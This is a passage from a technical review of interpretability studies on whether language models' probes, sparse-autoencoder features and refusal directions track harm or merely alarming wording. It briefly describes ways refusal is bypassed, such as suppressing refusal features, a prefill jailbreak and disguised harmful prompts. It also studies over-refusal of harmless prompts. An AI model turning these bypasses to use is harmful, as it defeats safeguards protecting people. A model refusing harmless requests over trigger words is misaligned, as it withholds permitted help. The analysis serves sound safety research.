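In the caption to their table of these results, Wang and colleagues write that the probes "maintain high accuracy on cleaned malicious content", which contradicts the numbers in the table. The caption might make sense if "harmful" counted as the correct answer for a substitute, but then 24.4% would mean that the probe classified about three quarters of the substitutes as benign, which would be a success. The rest of the paper fits only the reading in which "benign" is the correct answer. Wang and colleagues describe the low figures as a failure, and they attribute the recovery after paraphrasing to the probes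 now correctly identifying the text as benign.

Some of the substitutes were probably poor. In their instructions to GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues gave "lauder clothes", which isn't English, as an example replacement for "launder money". GPT-4o may also have left a few requests harmful, in which case a probe's correct answer was counted as an error. But these problems are unlikely to explain error rates above 60%. GPT-4o had removed the dangerous terms, so the most likely cause is the remaining phrasing, and the recovery after paraphrasing supports this.

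A test on paraphrases of the original harmful prompts is missing. Harmful content would matter if the probes still flagged the paraphrases, but if they labelled them harmless, they would be detecting little more than the phrasing of AdvBench and HarmBench. The second result is quite possible, since the probes tested on new collections labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless. That tendency may also explain some of the recovery.

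### Why the failure does not show that the model lacks a harm signal

A probe trained to distinguish AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts can use wording, because wording helps predict the labels. It can therefore fail on the substitutes even if the model represents harm perfectly well. The invented model with one trigger word illustrates this. Its harm signal u has length 1, and its word signal v has length 2 and is at right angles to u. Suppose v now represents AdvBench's overall phrasing, which every harmful training prompt has and no harmless one has.

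The harmful training prompts then all have activation u + v, and the harmless ones have activation 0. An SVM gets the widest gap by placing its boundary halfway along the line between the two points. This amounts to scoring each prompt by its dot product with u + v and flagging every score above 2.5. The scores are:

- harmful, with AdvBench phrasing: 1 + 4 = 5
- harmless substitute, with AdvBench phrasing: 4
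- harmful, with other phrasing: 1
- harmless, with other phrasing: 0

The probe classifies its training collections perfectly, but it flags the harmless substitute and misses the harmful prompt with new phrasing, the two failures that Wang and colleagues observed. If the probe were instead trained on harmful prompts and their substitutes, the activations would be u + v and v, which differ only by u, and the probe would label all four kinds of prompt correctly.

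The example also shows that accuracy can miss an effect of harm on a probe's output. The flawed probe gives the harmful prompt a higher score than its substitute (5 against 4), but both scores are above the boundary, so the difference doesn't affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues could test for this effect in their data by counting how often an original scores higher than its own substitute.

They checked whether the failure depended on their choice of layer or classifier. Probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval scored between 23 and 46% on AdvBench, whether they used the first, a middle or the last layer. On the substitutes, logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the SVM, with accuracies of roughly 23 to 30% for Gemma. Probes on base models, which have not had chat training, also failed on AdvBench. On the familiar collections, even probes on the first layer,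 where the model has done very little processing, were 94 to 98% accurate, as one would expect if surface cues were enough.

All of these probes were trained on unmatched collections, and changing the layer or the classifier doesn't remove the confound from the data. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from this consistency that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm".

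They also plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. The harmful prompts and their substitutes overlapped in the plot. But phrasing would also dominate such a plot in the invented model, because v is twice as long as u. A real harm signal could lie along a direction the plot leaves out.

Wang and colleagues infer that the models can recognise harm and that the probes fail to use this ability. When they asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models were right on 96.5 to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The inference is plausible, since the models needed no training examples from these collections. But a model that relied on alarming words would also do well on all four, and the published results don't include the models' judgements of the substitutes.

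To show that a model has no usable harm signal, a researcher would have to train a probe on matched pairs, where wording no longer predicts the label, and test it on new pairs with different words and topics. If the probe did no better than chance, that would count against a linear harm signal at the layer and position tested. The existing substitutes would allow this experiment. For example, a probe could be trained on AdvBench originals and their substitutes, then tested on the HarmBench pairs. If the probe succeeded, its accuracy would still need to be compared with a text classifier's, because the words that GPT-4o inserted could themselves predict the label.

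### Training on style-swapped and matched prompts

Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, changed the training data in this direction. They collected harmful prompts from AdvBench and four other sources, and harmless ones from Alpaca. They then had a language model take one prompt of each kind and write a harmless request in the style of the harmful one and a harmful request in the style of the harmless one. In their printed example, the original prompts are a "How can I" question and an "Identify" command, and the new requests swap these forms, so each form appears once with each label.

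The final set contained 4,982 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. Collu and colleagues grouped prompts that were similar in meaning and wording, and kept each group on one side of the split. They trained a separate probe for every layer, at the last token of the prompt, in three models with 3, 4 and 27 billion parameters. Linear probes were 88 to 89% accurate after the first layer, and reached 99.2 to 99.5% at the best layers in the first half of each model. Collu and colleagues picked these best layers by test accuracy, which slightly inflates those figures, but neighbouring layers did almost as well.

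Guessing would give about 50%, so the first-layer result is high, given that activations there reflect little more than a mixture of words. It suggests that vocabulary still predicted most of the labels after the swap. The swap changes register and sentence form but has much less effect on trigger words or topic, because a harmful request in Alpaca's style still has to name something harmful. The further ten points that the probes gained in later layers are better evidence that they detect something beyond individual words, but the gain could also reflect phrases or topics that take a few layers to process.

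Style was probably not fully balanced either. The five harmful collections supplied 3,620 prompts before filtering, so up to 73% of the harmful prompts in the final set could be in their original style. If the harmless prompts had the same mix, a rule based on style alone could be right up to 73% of the time. Collu and colleagues compared their linear probes with small neural networks but not with a classifier that uses only the text, which would have shown how well wording alone separates harmful from harmless prompts.

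The labels are also ambiguous, because Collu and colleagues filtered out harmful prompts that did not make an aligned model refuse, so harm and refusal largely coincide in their data. They describe what the probes detect as refusal, but acknowledge that confounds may remain. One model may answer a prompt that another refuses, so the labels depend partly on the model, and they suggest that this may contribute to the high accuracy in early layers. They recommend testing the probes on independently constructed datasets.

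*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* comes closer to training on matched pairs and testing on new ones. XSTest has 18 types of prompt, ten safe and eight unsafe. The researcher merged them into eight groups, so that safe prompts are in the same group as the unsafe prompts that share their alarming words. Each probe was trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, where a keyword learned from the others would help little.

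On these unseen groups, probes on four base models scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher in AUROC than the best text classifier. The base models had no chat training, so the advantage doesn't come from training to refuse. The gap shows that their activations contain more information about these prompts than a text classifier could learn from a few hundred examples.

But the additional information need not be about harm. A language model has learned from its general training that a Python process is software, information that a classifier lacks if it has never seen the phrase. A probe might use a general cue such as "the target is a person", which would help with several XSTest groups but is not the same as harm. The same probes, trained on all of XSTest, flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. The researcher concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance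 of harm.

### 12% or 80% false alarms on XSTest

Wang and colleagues also ran their probes on XSTest's safe prompts. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of them. Kwon did a similar test with a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, got only 12%, and concluded that the probe responds to harm and not to "scary surface". The two set-ups differ in several respects:

| | Wang and colleagues | Kwon |
|---|---|---|
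| Model size | 4 billion parameters and up | 1.5 to 3.8 billion in the main experiments |
| Layer | Last | 12, a middle layer |
| Position | Last token | Last token of the prompt |
| Classifier | SVM | Logistic regression |
| Threshold | The SVM's own boundary | A predicted probability of 0.5 |
| Safe XSTest prompts flagged | 40 to 80% | 12% |
| Result on unsafe XSTest prompts | None reported | Mean score of 0.49 |

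The choice of layer and classifier is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues got poor results on new collections with every layer they tried, and poor results in their tests with substitutes with every classifier they tried. This evidence is indirect, because they didn't report the same variations for XSTest.

The threshold may matter more. Kwon's probe gave the unsafe XSTest prompts an average score of 0.49, compared with 0.97 for AdvBench prompts, so it probably missed about half of the unsafe ones. A probe that seldom flags anything in the new collection will also raise few false alarms. Wang and colleagues report false alarms on the safe prompts but not how many unsafe prompts the same probes caught.

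AUROC avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Kwon's probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on XSTest, which is clearly better than chance but far below the 0.99 or more that Kwon's probes reached when separating AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts.

Changing the threshold alone can greatly change a probe's false alarm rate. Suppose that the scores of the safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.79, the centres of the curves are 1.14 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 12% of the safe prompts then catches about 49% of the unsafe ones, while a lower threshold that flags 64% of the safe prompts catches about 93%. The false alarm rates of 40 to 80% that Wang and colleagues found would also fit this probe if theirs caught 81 to 98% of the unsafe prompts.

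Kwon observed almost the same shift after adding a second source of harmful training prompts, MaliciousInstruct, to make the probe less dependent on AdvBench's phrasing. The mean score of the unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 0.49 to 0.89, but the safe prompts' mean score also rose, from 0.21 to 0.61, and the false alarm rate went from 12% to 64%. Kwon describes this as a collapse in specificity. However, the AUROC fell only from 0.79 to 0.78, so the probe ranked the prompts about as well as before but gave nearly all of them higher scores.

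Register could produce such a shift. If the added harmful prompts included many questions while the harmless ones from Alpaca were still mostly commands, the question form would become a sign of harm and raise the score of every XSTest prompt, since all of them are questions. Adding sources of harmful prompts therefore doesn't remove a confound unless the researcher also adds matching harmless prompts, and it can introduce a new one.

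Neither 12% nor 64% is a good measure of how much the probe depends on alarming words. The AUROC of 0.79 is better evidence that the probe uses more than those words, but this score still needs a baseline. A text classifier trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts and tested on XSTest would show how much of the 0.79 comes from vocabulary.

### How researchers find and label sparse features

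A probe finds one direction for a label that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks for many directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation z as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

z = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + error

Each vector v is called a feature, and the number a in front of it is the feature's strength on the current token. The vector b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to keep the error small and most of the strengths at zero, in the hope that each feature will then stand for one recognisable thing.

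Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the features behind refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used public autoencoders with 32 and 8 times as many features as an activation has dimensions. They computed a refusal direction by difference in means and kept the ten features in each layer closest to it in direction. From these, they selected the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the first token of the reply. Turning these features down made the models comply with harmful requests, so the features affect refusal.

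Neither step of this search excludes features that respond to wording rather than harm. The refusal direction can include any difference in phrasing between the harmful and harmless instructions. The second step discards features that don't influence refusal, but over-refusal suggests that a feature for an alarming word may well influence it.

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and having a language model summarise what they have in common. If those texts are about burglary, the summary will probably mention burglary or crime, whether the feature responds to the crime itself, the word "burglary" or break-ins in detective novels. Yeo and colleagues warn that such explanations "can be unfaithful", and they sorted their features by a different method.

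They ran the search separately on seven categories of harmful request. They labeled the features found in all seven "refusal" features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest "harm" features, reasoning that refusal is common to every category while each kind of harm is specific to some. But by this definition, a feature that responds to the vocabulary of one category would also count as a harm feature.

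Yeo and colleagues then found good evidence that the harm features influence the refusal features. Pushing the harm features to negative values lowered the strength of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while doing the same to a random set of features 100 times as large lowered it by only 5% and 19%. This doesn't show whether the harm features respond to harm or to a word, since a model that refused because of a word would produce the same pattern.

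The refusal features are strongest on the template markers after the message. The harm features that matter most tend to be active on a related word in the prompt, according to an example from Yeo and colleagues. They read this as a sign that the features are relevant, but a feature for the word itself would behave the same way.

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the refusal features make a better probe than the full activation. They trained both kinds of probe on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmful prompts that were disguised as innocent and that the models had answered. The probe on refusal features scored 0.85 in Gemma and 0.66 in Llama, while the probe on the full activation scored 0.52 and 0.03.

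Yeo and colleagues count "harmless" as the right answer for a disguised harmful prompt that the model did not refuse, so these scores measure how well a probe predicts refusal rather than how well it detects harm. The full-activation probe in Llama scored 0.03 because it labelled about 97% of the disguised harmful prompts as harmful. It therefore detected harm very well, unless it would also flag harmless prompts with the same kind of disguise.

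### Two tests for a "harm" label

A probe or feature that detects harm rather than wording should stay low when the trigger word occurs without the harm and high when the harm occurs without the word. The invented example below applies these two tests to the word "steal". The first column lists what a feature might represent, and the others show whether it would be active by the end of each prompt.

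| What the feature stands for | How do I steal my neighbour's parcel? | How do I steal a base in baseball? | How do I make my parcels harder to steal? | How do I take my neighbour's parcel without her noticing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "steal" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Steal" in its criminal sense | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Theft as a subject | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A request for help with theft | Yes | No | No | Yes |

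Only the word feature fails the baseball question, which is the most obvious control. The question about protecting parcels is a harder test because it uses "steal" in its ordinary sense for a harmless purpose, so a feature for theft as a subject would fail it. Only the feature in the last row classifies all four prompts correctly, but it is specific to theft. A general harm feature would have to pass the same tests with other kinds of harm.

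The result also depends on where in the prompt the researcher measures. The first two questions in the table both begin with "How do I steal", so every feature has the same strength at "steal" in both, even though one question is about theft and the other about baseball. A researcher who measured only at that word could not tell a harm feature from a word feature. The difference can appear only at later tokens, such as the template markers.

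Kwon's probe offers some evidence on the test without the trigger word. In a separate experiment, it scored AdvBench prompts almost equally high with and without trigger words, but those prompts still shared AdvBench's phrasing. An encoded request would be a more extreme case because it contains none of the familiar words.

Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o turn disguised harmful prompts back into openly harmful ones, and kept the pairs where the tested model had answered the disguised version but refused the open one. In Gemma, their harm features were 49% weaker on the disguised versions, and the difference arose mainly at the final template markers. In Llama, the features were only 10% weaker, so they seem to stay active despite a good deal of rewording. But GPT-4o's rewriting changed much more than one word, and a disguised prompt may still contain the trigger word.

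Yeo and colleagues found these features in seven categories of requests, all of them harmful. To test the features on the same words without the harm, they would need a harmless prompt for each trigger word, such as the question about protecting parcels.

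## Does a model refuse because of harm or because of alarming words?

A model may represent harm accurately and still refuse for some other reason, so evidence from probes and features is not enough to determine why it refuses. A more direct test uses a two-by-two design, counting refusals for harmful and harmless prompts, each with and without trigger words.

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts with a trigger word and 80% of those without one. It also refuses 30% of harmless prompts with a trigger word and 20% of those without one. Harm raises the refusal rate by 60 percentage points with or without a trigger word, and a trigger word raises it by 10 points for both harmful and harmless prompts. These average differences are called main effects.

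There is an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on the other. If the model refused 60% of the harmless prompts with a trigger word instead of 30%, the word would add 40 points to harmless prompts and only 10 to harmful ones. The main effect of the word would be 25 points, a poor estimate of its effect on either kind of prompt.

### Kwon's four groups of prompts

Kwon filled each of the four groups with 120 existing prompts. Kwon used a list of trigger words in eight categories, including violence, drugs and fraud, to divide AdvBench's harmful prompts into those with and without a listed word. The harmless prompts that sound alarming were safe prompts from XSTest, and the plain harmless ones came from Alpaca. Kwon fixed the word list and the labels before looking at any results, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase. The table gives the refusal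 rates for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% | 51 points |
| Difference | 41 points | 92 points | |

Averaged over the table, harm raises refusal by about 67 points and alarming wording by about 26. The two factors interact strongly, since alarming wording raises refusal by 51 points for harmless prompts and not at all for harmful ones. Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm and secondarily on wording, and has withdrawn an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm.

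Kwon also fitted a logistic regression, which models the probability p of a refusal as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · harm + c · words

where "harm" and "words" are each 1 or 0. The estimates were b = 5.12 and c = 2.20, and Kwon takes the larger coefficient as further evidence that harm dominates. But the value 5.12 means very little. The model refused every harmful prompt, so an ordinary fit would push b towards infinity. A finite estimate implies that the software penalised large coefficients, and the default penalty in scikit-learn, the library Kwon used, reproduces both numbers to within 0.1 from the four refusal rates. With a weaker penalty or more prompts, b would have been larger. Without the penalty, c would depend on the harmless prompts alone and come to about 2.8.

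The study is a preprint by a single author, and both models in this experiment have fewer than 2 billion parameters.

### What a refusal rate of 100% can hide

The model refused every harmful prompt, whether the wording was plain or alarming. Because the rate with plain wording was already 100%, this comparison can't show whether alarming wording increases refusal. On the harmless prompts, alarming wording raised the refusal rate from 8% to 59%, which multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17. Suppose it did the same for harmful prompts, and that the underlying refusal rate with plain wording was 99.3%. The rate with alarming wording would then be 99.96%, and we would expect the model to answer fewer than one of the 120 prompts in either group. The two observed rates of 100% are therefore compatible with an equally large effect on the odds for harmful prompts. They do show that the model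 doesn't need a listed trigger word to refuse.

Kwon therefore repeated the experiment on SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses harmful prompts less reliably. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with trigger words, 59% of those without, and 12% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming. The regression coefficients were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for trigger words. These are easier to trust because neither harmful group had a refusal rate near 100%.

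With 120 prompts in each group, the 7-point difference has a 95% interval of about −5 to 19 points. Although Kwon calls the difference real but small, the result is compatible with no word effect and rules out only a large one.

Another test used a weak version of a jailbreak that supplies the start of the model's reply. Qwen still refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered the other 29. Kwon's harm probe score predicted which prompts Qwen refused with an AUROC of 0.63 at the usual layer and 0.72 at the best layer. The number of listed trigger words and the prompt length barely beat chance, at 0.50 to 0.54. This again favours harm over listed words as the explanation for refusal, but with so few prompts, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction.

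### Comparing prompts from the same collection

The trigger-word comparison is better controlled for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, because both harmful groups come from AdvBench and share its phrasing. The harmless comparison uses XSTest questions and Alpaca prompts, which are mostly commands. Kwon acknowledges this difference and treats the measured effect as an upper bound on the effect of trigger words.

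Even the upper bound is uncertain, because Kwon defines "alarming wording" differently for harmful and harmless prompts. Harmful prompts count as alarming if they contain a listed trigger word. Only 54 harmless prompts met that requirement, so Kwon drew the alarming harmless group from all of XSTest's safe prompts, most of which probably contain no listed word. This mismatch makes the interaction hard to interpret. Comparing the 54 prompts with the rest of XSTest's safe prompts would keep the source fixed, as the AdvBench comparison does.

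For the AdvBench comparison, Kwon sorted existing prompts without editing them, so the two groups can differ in topic and severity. The group without listed words still includes requests that name the harm plainly, such as ones about insider trading and destroying a boss's car. The comparison is therefore evidence against the listed words being decisive, but it doesn't rule out that other wording is.

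Both harm comparisons in the table also use prompts from different datasets, AdvBench against XSTest or Alpaca, so some of the 41- and 92-point differences could come from AdvBench's phrasing. Comparing refusal rates on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts would be a better test of harm, because the unsafe prompts are minimal edits of the safe ones.

### Harmful purposes in ordinary words

If harm alone drove refusal, a model should also refuse requests that are harmful only because of their purpose. Kwon tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with 24 requests that could serve a good or bad purpose, such as getting into a locked phone. The model refused 33% of them when the user gave an innocent reason (it was their own phone), 62% when the user gave no reason, and 71% when the reason was harmful (reading an ex-partner's messages).

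The stated purpose clearly matters, since the model refused more than twice as often when the same request had a harmful purpose rather than an innocent one. But it still answered 7 of the 24 requests with an openly harmful purpose, whereas it refused every AdvBench prompt in the two-by-two experiment. These requests may be less severe than AdvBench's, and the sample is small.

Other models differ widely on such requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B refused at most about 17% of requests with harmful intent at any of four severity levels, while Llama 3.1 8B refused 9 out of 10. Reblitz-Richardson considers OLMo's low rate consistent with refusal depending on how harmful a request looks on the surface. The experiment can't confirm this because it doesn't vary trigger words, and the rates suggest it used only about six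 prompts at each level. Still, the gap between the two models makes it risky to generalise from Qwen.

### Scoring words by their effect on refusal

Zhang and colleagues started from the words instead. They used their direction, derived from pairs of alarming and neutral words, to score 71,583 words for Qwen3.5 4B. They added each word to the end of 48 harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse and measured how far the activation just before the reply moved along the direction. In symbols, the score of a word w is

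s(w) = average over prompts p of d · (x(p + w) − x(p)) / σ

where d is the direction with length one, x is the activation and p + w is the prompt with the word added. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of d · x over a large set of harmless prompts, puts the scores on a common scale. (They summed the shifts at the last two positions before the reply.) Scores from two separate halves of the prompts ranked the words almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95.

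Because a shift in activations may not change behaviour, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the scores predict refusal. They picked 40 words from across the range of scores and added them to 64 new prompts that Qwen3.5 4B refused about half the time. The lowest-scoring words lowered refusal by 16.5 points and the highest-scoring raised it by 36.7. The correlation between score and change in refusal was 0.92. In seven other models, each with its own scores, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

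A word's score also depends on the prompts used to measure it. When the team rescored the vocabulary on 40 harmless prompts that the model almost never refuses, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.32. For example, "hack" fell from the 99th percentile to the 49th, and "bomb" from the 97th to the 70th. A word may have a strong effect in an already suspicious prompt but an ordinary one in an innocent prompt.

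### Replacing one word in a natural prompt

Adding a stray word to a prompt is artificial, so Zhang and colleagues also replaced words that were already there. In each harmless prompt, they replaced the highest-scoring word with a synonym proposed by a language model. To control for the effect of changing any word, they replaced an inert word, one with a score near zero, in the same way. The table gives the fall in refusal in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

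| Model | Harmless prompts refused originally | Harmless, alarming word replaced | Harmless, inert word replaced | Harmful, alarming word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33% | 14.5 (11.0 to 18.1) | 3.6 | 15.7 (12.3 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 63% | 24.6 (20.3 to 28.8) | 1.8 | 19.5 (15.8 to 23.1) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 93% | 27.8 (22.9 to 32.6) | 3.7 | 11.4 (8.4 to 14.3) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94% | 23.2 (18.5 to 28.0) | 2.3 | 9.1 (6.6 to 11.8) |
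| Qwen3.5 27B | 90% | 28.7 (23.6 to 34.0) | 5.0 | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 5.2 (2.7 to 7.8) | 1.1 | 22.6 (18.9 to 26.5) |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 88% | 26.1 (21.0 to 31.4) | 2.3 | 12.4 (8.8 to 16.0) |
| Phi 4 mini | 48% | 20.4 (15.8 to 25.1) | 3.3 | 17.4 (14.0 to 21.0) |

On harmless prompts, the alarming word had a much larger effect than the inert one in every model. The results for harmful prompts have no inert-word control, so a few of those points may come from editing alone. Those results also cover only 64% of the harmful prompts. For another quarter, the team found no synonym that kept the meaning without a harmful association, so this method can't separate harm from wording in those prompts.

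On harmful prompts, refusals fell more than harmful answers rose. In Qwen3.5 27B, refusals fell by 7.6 points but harmful answers rose by only 0.4, and the largest rise in harmful answers in any model was 4.1. Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if the model said that it could not, would not or was not allowed to help, so a reply that changed the subject without saying so did not count. In many cases, the word may have affected how the model declined more than whether it helped.

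Some replacements also changed the request. Two language models that had not written the replacements compared each edited prompt with its original. They judged that only 33% and 53% of the edited harmless prompts still made the same request, as did 58% and 71% of the harmful ones. For the inert-word control, the figures were 81% and 95%. Among the edits that both models judged to keep the request the same, replacing the alarming word lowered the refusal rate by 5 to 20 percentage points for harmless prompts and by 1 to 10 for harmful ones, though some of the smaller effects were indistinguishable from zero. These lower figures are better estimates of how wording affects refusal when the request stays the same.

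### How harm can dominate while words still matter

Kwon found that alarming words had little or no effect on how often models refused harmful prompts, while Zhang and colleagues found effects of up to 23 points. The two results are compatible because the same push towards refusal changes the refusal rate most when the model is otherwise about as likely to refuse as to comply.

In Qwen3.5 27B, replacing the alarming word lowered refusal of harmless prompts by 29 points, from 90% to 61%, which divides the odds of refusal by about 5.6. For a prompt that a model refuses 99% of the time, the same change in odds lowers the rate by only about 4 points, to 95%.

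The table fits this account, although an average over many prompts doesn't behave exactly like a single prompt. In six of the eight models, the replacement had a smaller effect on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The exceptions are Llama and the smallest Qwen model, which refused only 13% and 33% of the harmless prompts before the replacement, so there were few refusals for it to remove.

The choice of prompts and words also contributes to the difference. Zhang and colleagues used harmless prompts that most models refuse, so the effects they measured are weak evidence about ordinary requests. They also targeted the most alarming word in each prompt, whereas Kwon used a fixed list, so a harmful prompt in Kwon's plain group could still contain an alarming word that wasn't on the list.

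### When a word is legitimate evidence of harm

One could object that a model isn't making a mistake when it takes words into account, because they carry information about whether a prompt is harmful. Suppose, as in the invented example with one trigger word, that the word appears in 80% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, and that 1% of prompts are harmful. Seeing the word multiplies the odds of harm by 80/5 = 16, from 1:99 to 16:99, so the probability of harm rises from 1% to about 14%.

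But the word is useful only as long as the rest of the prompt leaves the question open. The phrase "a Python process" settles what "kill" means, and after that the verb says nothing more about harm. In general, a word has no further value as evidence when

P(harm | word, rest of prompt) = P(harm | rest of prompt)

If the word still raises refusal in such a case, the model is using a shortcut.

To test whether a model treats an alarming word as evidence of harm or refuses because of the word itself, researchers need two versions of a request that differ in that word but are equally likely to be harmful. They could ask people to rate that likelihood, showing each person only one version. If the ratings are the same but the model refuses one version more often, it is reacting to the word itself. If the ratings differ, some difference in refusal is justified.

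This also limits what researchers can conclude from over-refusal. A model may refuse a harmless prompt containing a trigger word for another reason, such as the topic, so researchers need the refusal rate for the same request without the word. Neither the 59% on XSTest nor its difference from Alpaca provides that. The synonym replacements that both judges accepted come closer, but the judges assessed whether the request was the same, not how likely it was to be harmful.

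Adding an unrelated word to a harmless prompt keeps the original request intact, but the model may still read the word as part of the request. When Zhang and colleagues added ten high-scoring words to 20 such prompts, the refusal rate was 37 points higher (28 to 47) than with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. It may have misread what the user wanted, but refusing could be reasonable given that reading.

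Context also seems to change how a word affects the model. XSTest contains both safe and unsafe prompts in which "kill" is the most alarming word, so a detector that responded only to individual words would score them alike. Zhang and colleagues' direction separated the safe prompts from the unsafe ones with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.998, although it was built from pairs of single words.

Training experiments offer another test of the objection. If a model needs trigger words to recognize harmful requests, making it less sensitive to those words should make it miss some of these requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained base models on 256 harmful prompts, paired either with a stock refusal followed by reasons or with the reasons alone. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training with the stock refusal and 71% after training without it. It complied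 with 2% of AdvBench prompts in both cases, but its compliance on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful prompts, was 2% with the stock refusal and 6% without it. Including the stock refusal thus made the model refuse many more safe prompts while adding very little safety.

Kim and Kim then trained five versions of the model on the same 256 prompts. For each version, the training response was the stock refusal only if the prompt contained one particular word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". They tested every version on 50 harmless prompts per word. On average, a version's answer rate on prompts with its own word was 11 percentage points lower than that of the other four versions. The gap was in this direction for all five words, though for "money" it was only 6 points, or three prompts out of 50. Because the training prompts were identical, each word was equally good evidence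 of harm for every version, so the difference in refusals must come from pairing the word with the stock refusal.

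## How does the choice of comparison prompts change the refusal direction?

A direction computed by difference-in-means contains whatever differs on average between the two groups of prompts. Researchers who compare different groups can therefore get different vectors from the same model and call each of them "the refusal direction".

The invented model with one trigger word can illustrate this if it also represents its own decision. Write the activation of a prompt as

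h = y·u + t·v + f·w

where y·u and t·v are the harm and trigger-word parts from before (u has length 1 and v has length 2), and f is 1 if the model is about to refuse. The new vector w has length 1 and is at right angles to the other two. The difference in means is then

d = Δy·u + Δt·v + Δf·w

where each Δ is the share of prompts with that property in one group minus the share in the other.

| Contrast set | Difference in means | Cosine with the first row |
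|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful against accepted harmless, from different collections | u + 0.75v + w | 1 |
| Refused harmful against accepted harmless, with matched wording | u + w | 0.69 |
| Refused against accepted, all harmful, with matched wording | w | 0.49 |
| Refused against accepted, all harmless, with the word 50 points more common in the refused group | 0.5v + w | 0.86 |
| Harmful against harmless, with matched wording and equal refusal rates | u | 0.49 |

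The direction from refused and accepted harmless prompts does not reflect harm, but it is still the most similar to the direction in the first row because both reflect the trigger word. A high cosine similarity between two directions may therefore come from a shared confound.

### Judging whether two directions differ

A cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what values chance would produce. Many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have activations with 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. But activations vary much more along some directions than others. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that activations in OLMo 3 7B vary along only about 15 effective dimensions at the position just before the reply. Random directions drawn to match this variation exceeded a cosine of 0.41 in 5% of cases, so a cosine of 0.3 at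 that position would be unremarkable.

Small samples lower a cosine too. Let D be the squared length of the true difference in means and V the total variance within each group. With n₁ and n₂ prompts, the estimated difference also contains random error, and its cosine with a precisely known direction shrinks by a factor of about

√( D / (D + V(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) )

If V is 20 times D, the factor is 0.95 for two groups of 400 prompts but 0.68 for groups of 41 and 29. A researcher can check for this by computing the direction twice, from separate halves of the prompts. Reblitz-Richardson found a reliability of 0.99 for directions computed from 400 prompts of each kind.

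The position and the contrast set can change the cosine even more. In GPT-OSS 20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.977 between a harm direction and a refusal direction at the last token of the request, where the two contrast sets overlapped. Reblitz-Richardson calls this result close to tautological, since two nearly identical comparisons have to give nearly identical vectors. The cosine was 0.49 inside the model's written reasoning, and 0.16 between the harm direction and a refusal direction from further downstream.

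The cosine similarity between two directions also doesn't show what either one does, so researchers steer with each direction and compare the behaviour. Two directions at nearly right angles can both cause refusals, for instance if one makes the request look harmful to the model and the other triggers a refusal directly. Researchers can also compare the directions on held-out prompts. The most useful are harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses, because a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction predict the same thing on ordinary prompts.

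### The end of the request and the end of the template

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues used such prompts to compare two token positions in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B: the last token of the user's instruction and the last template marker before the reply.

At each position and layer, they averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts and of accepted harmless ones, which gave two centres, m₁ and m₂. They then scored other prompts by

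s(h) = cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₂)

so that a positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful prompts. At the last token of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model had accepted mostly scored positive and harmless prompts that it had refused mostly scored negative. The scores there followed harm. At the last template marker the pattern reversed, and the scores followed refusal (in Llama 2, only in the later layers).

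The result at the template marker is more convincing than the one at the end of the instruction. The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, and Zhao and colleagues had put accepted XSTest prompts into the harmless group. Similar wording would therefore move the refused prompts towards the harmless centre, yet at the marker they were closer to the centre of the refused harmful prompts. At the end of the instruction, wording and harm both predict the observed result. XSTest prompts normally end in a question mark and AdvBench prompts mostly end in a word, and the last token dominated the harm scores that Chang and colleagues measured at this position.

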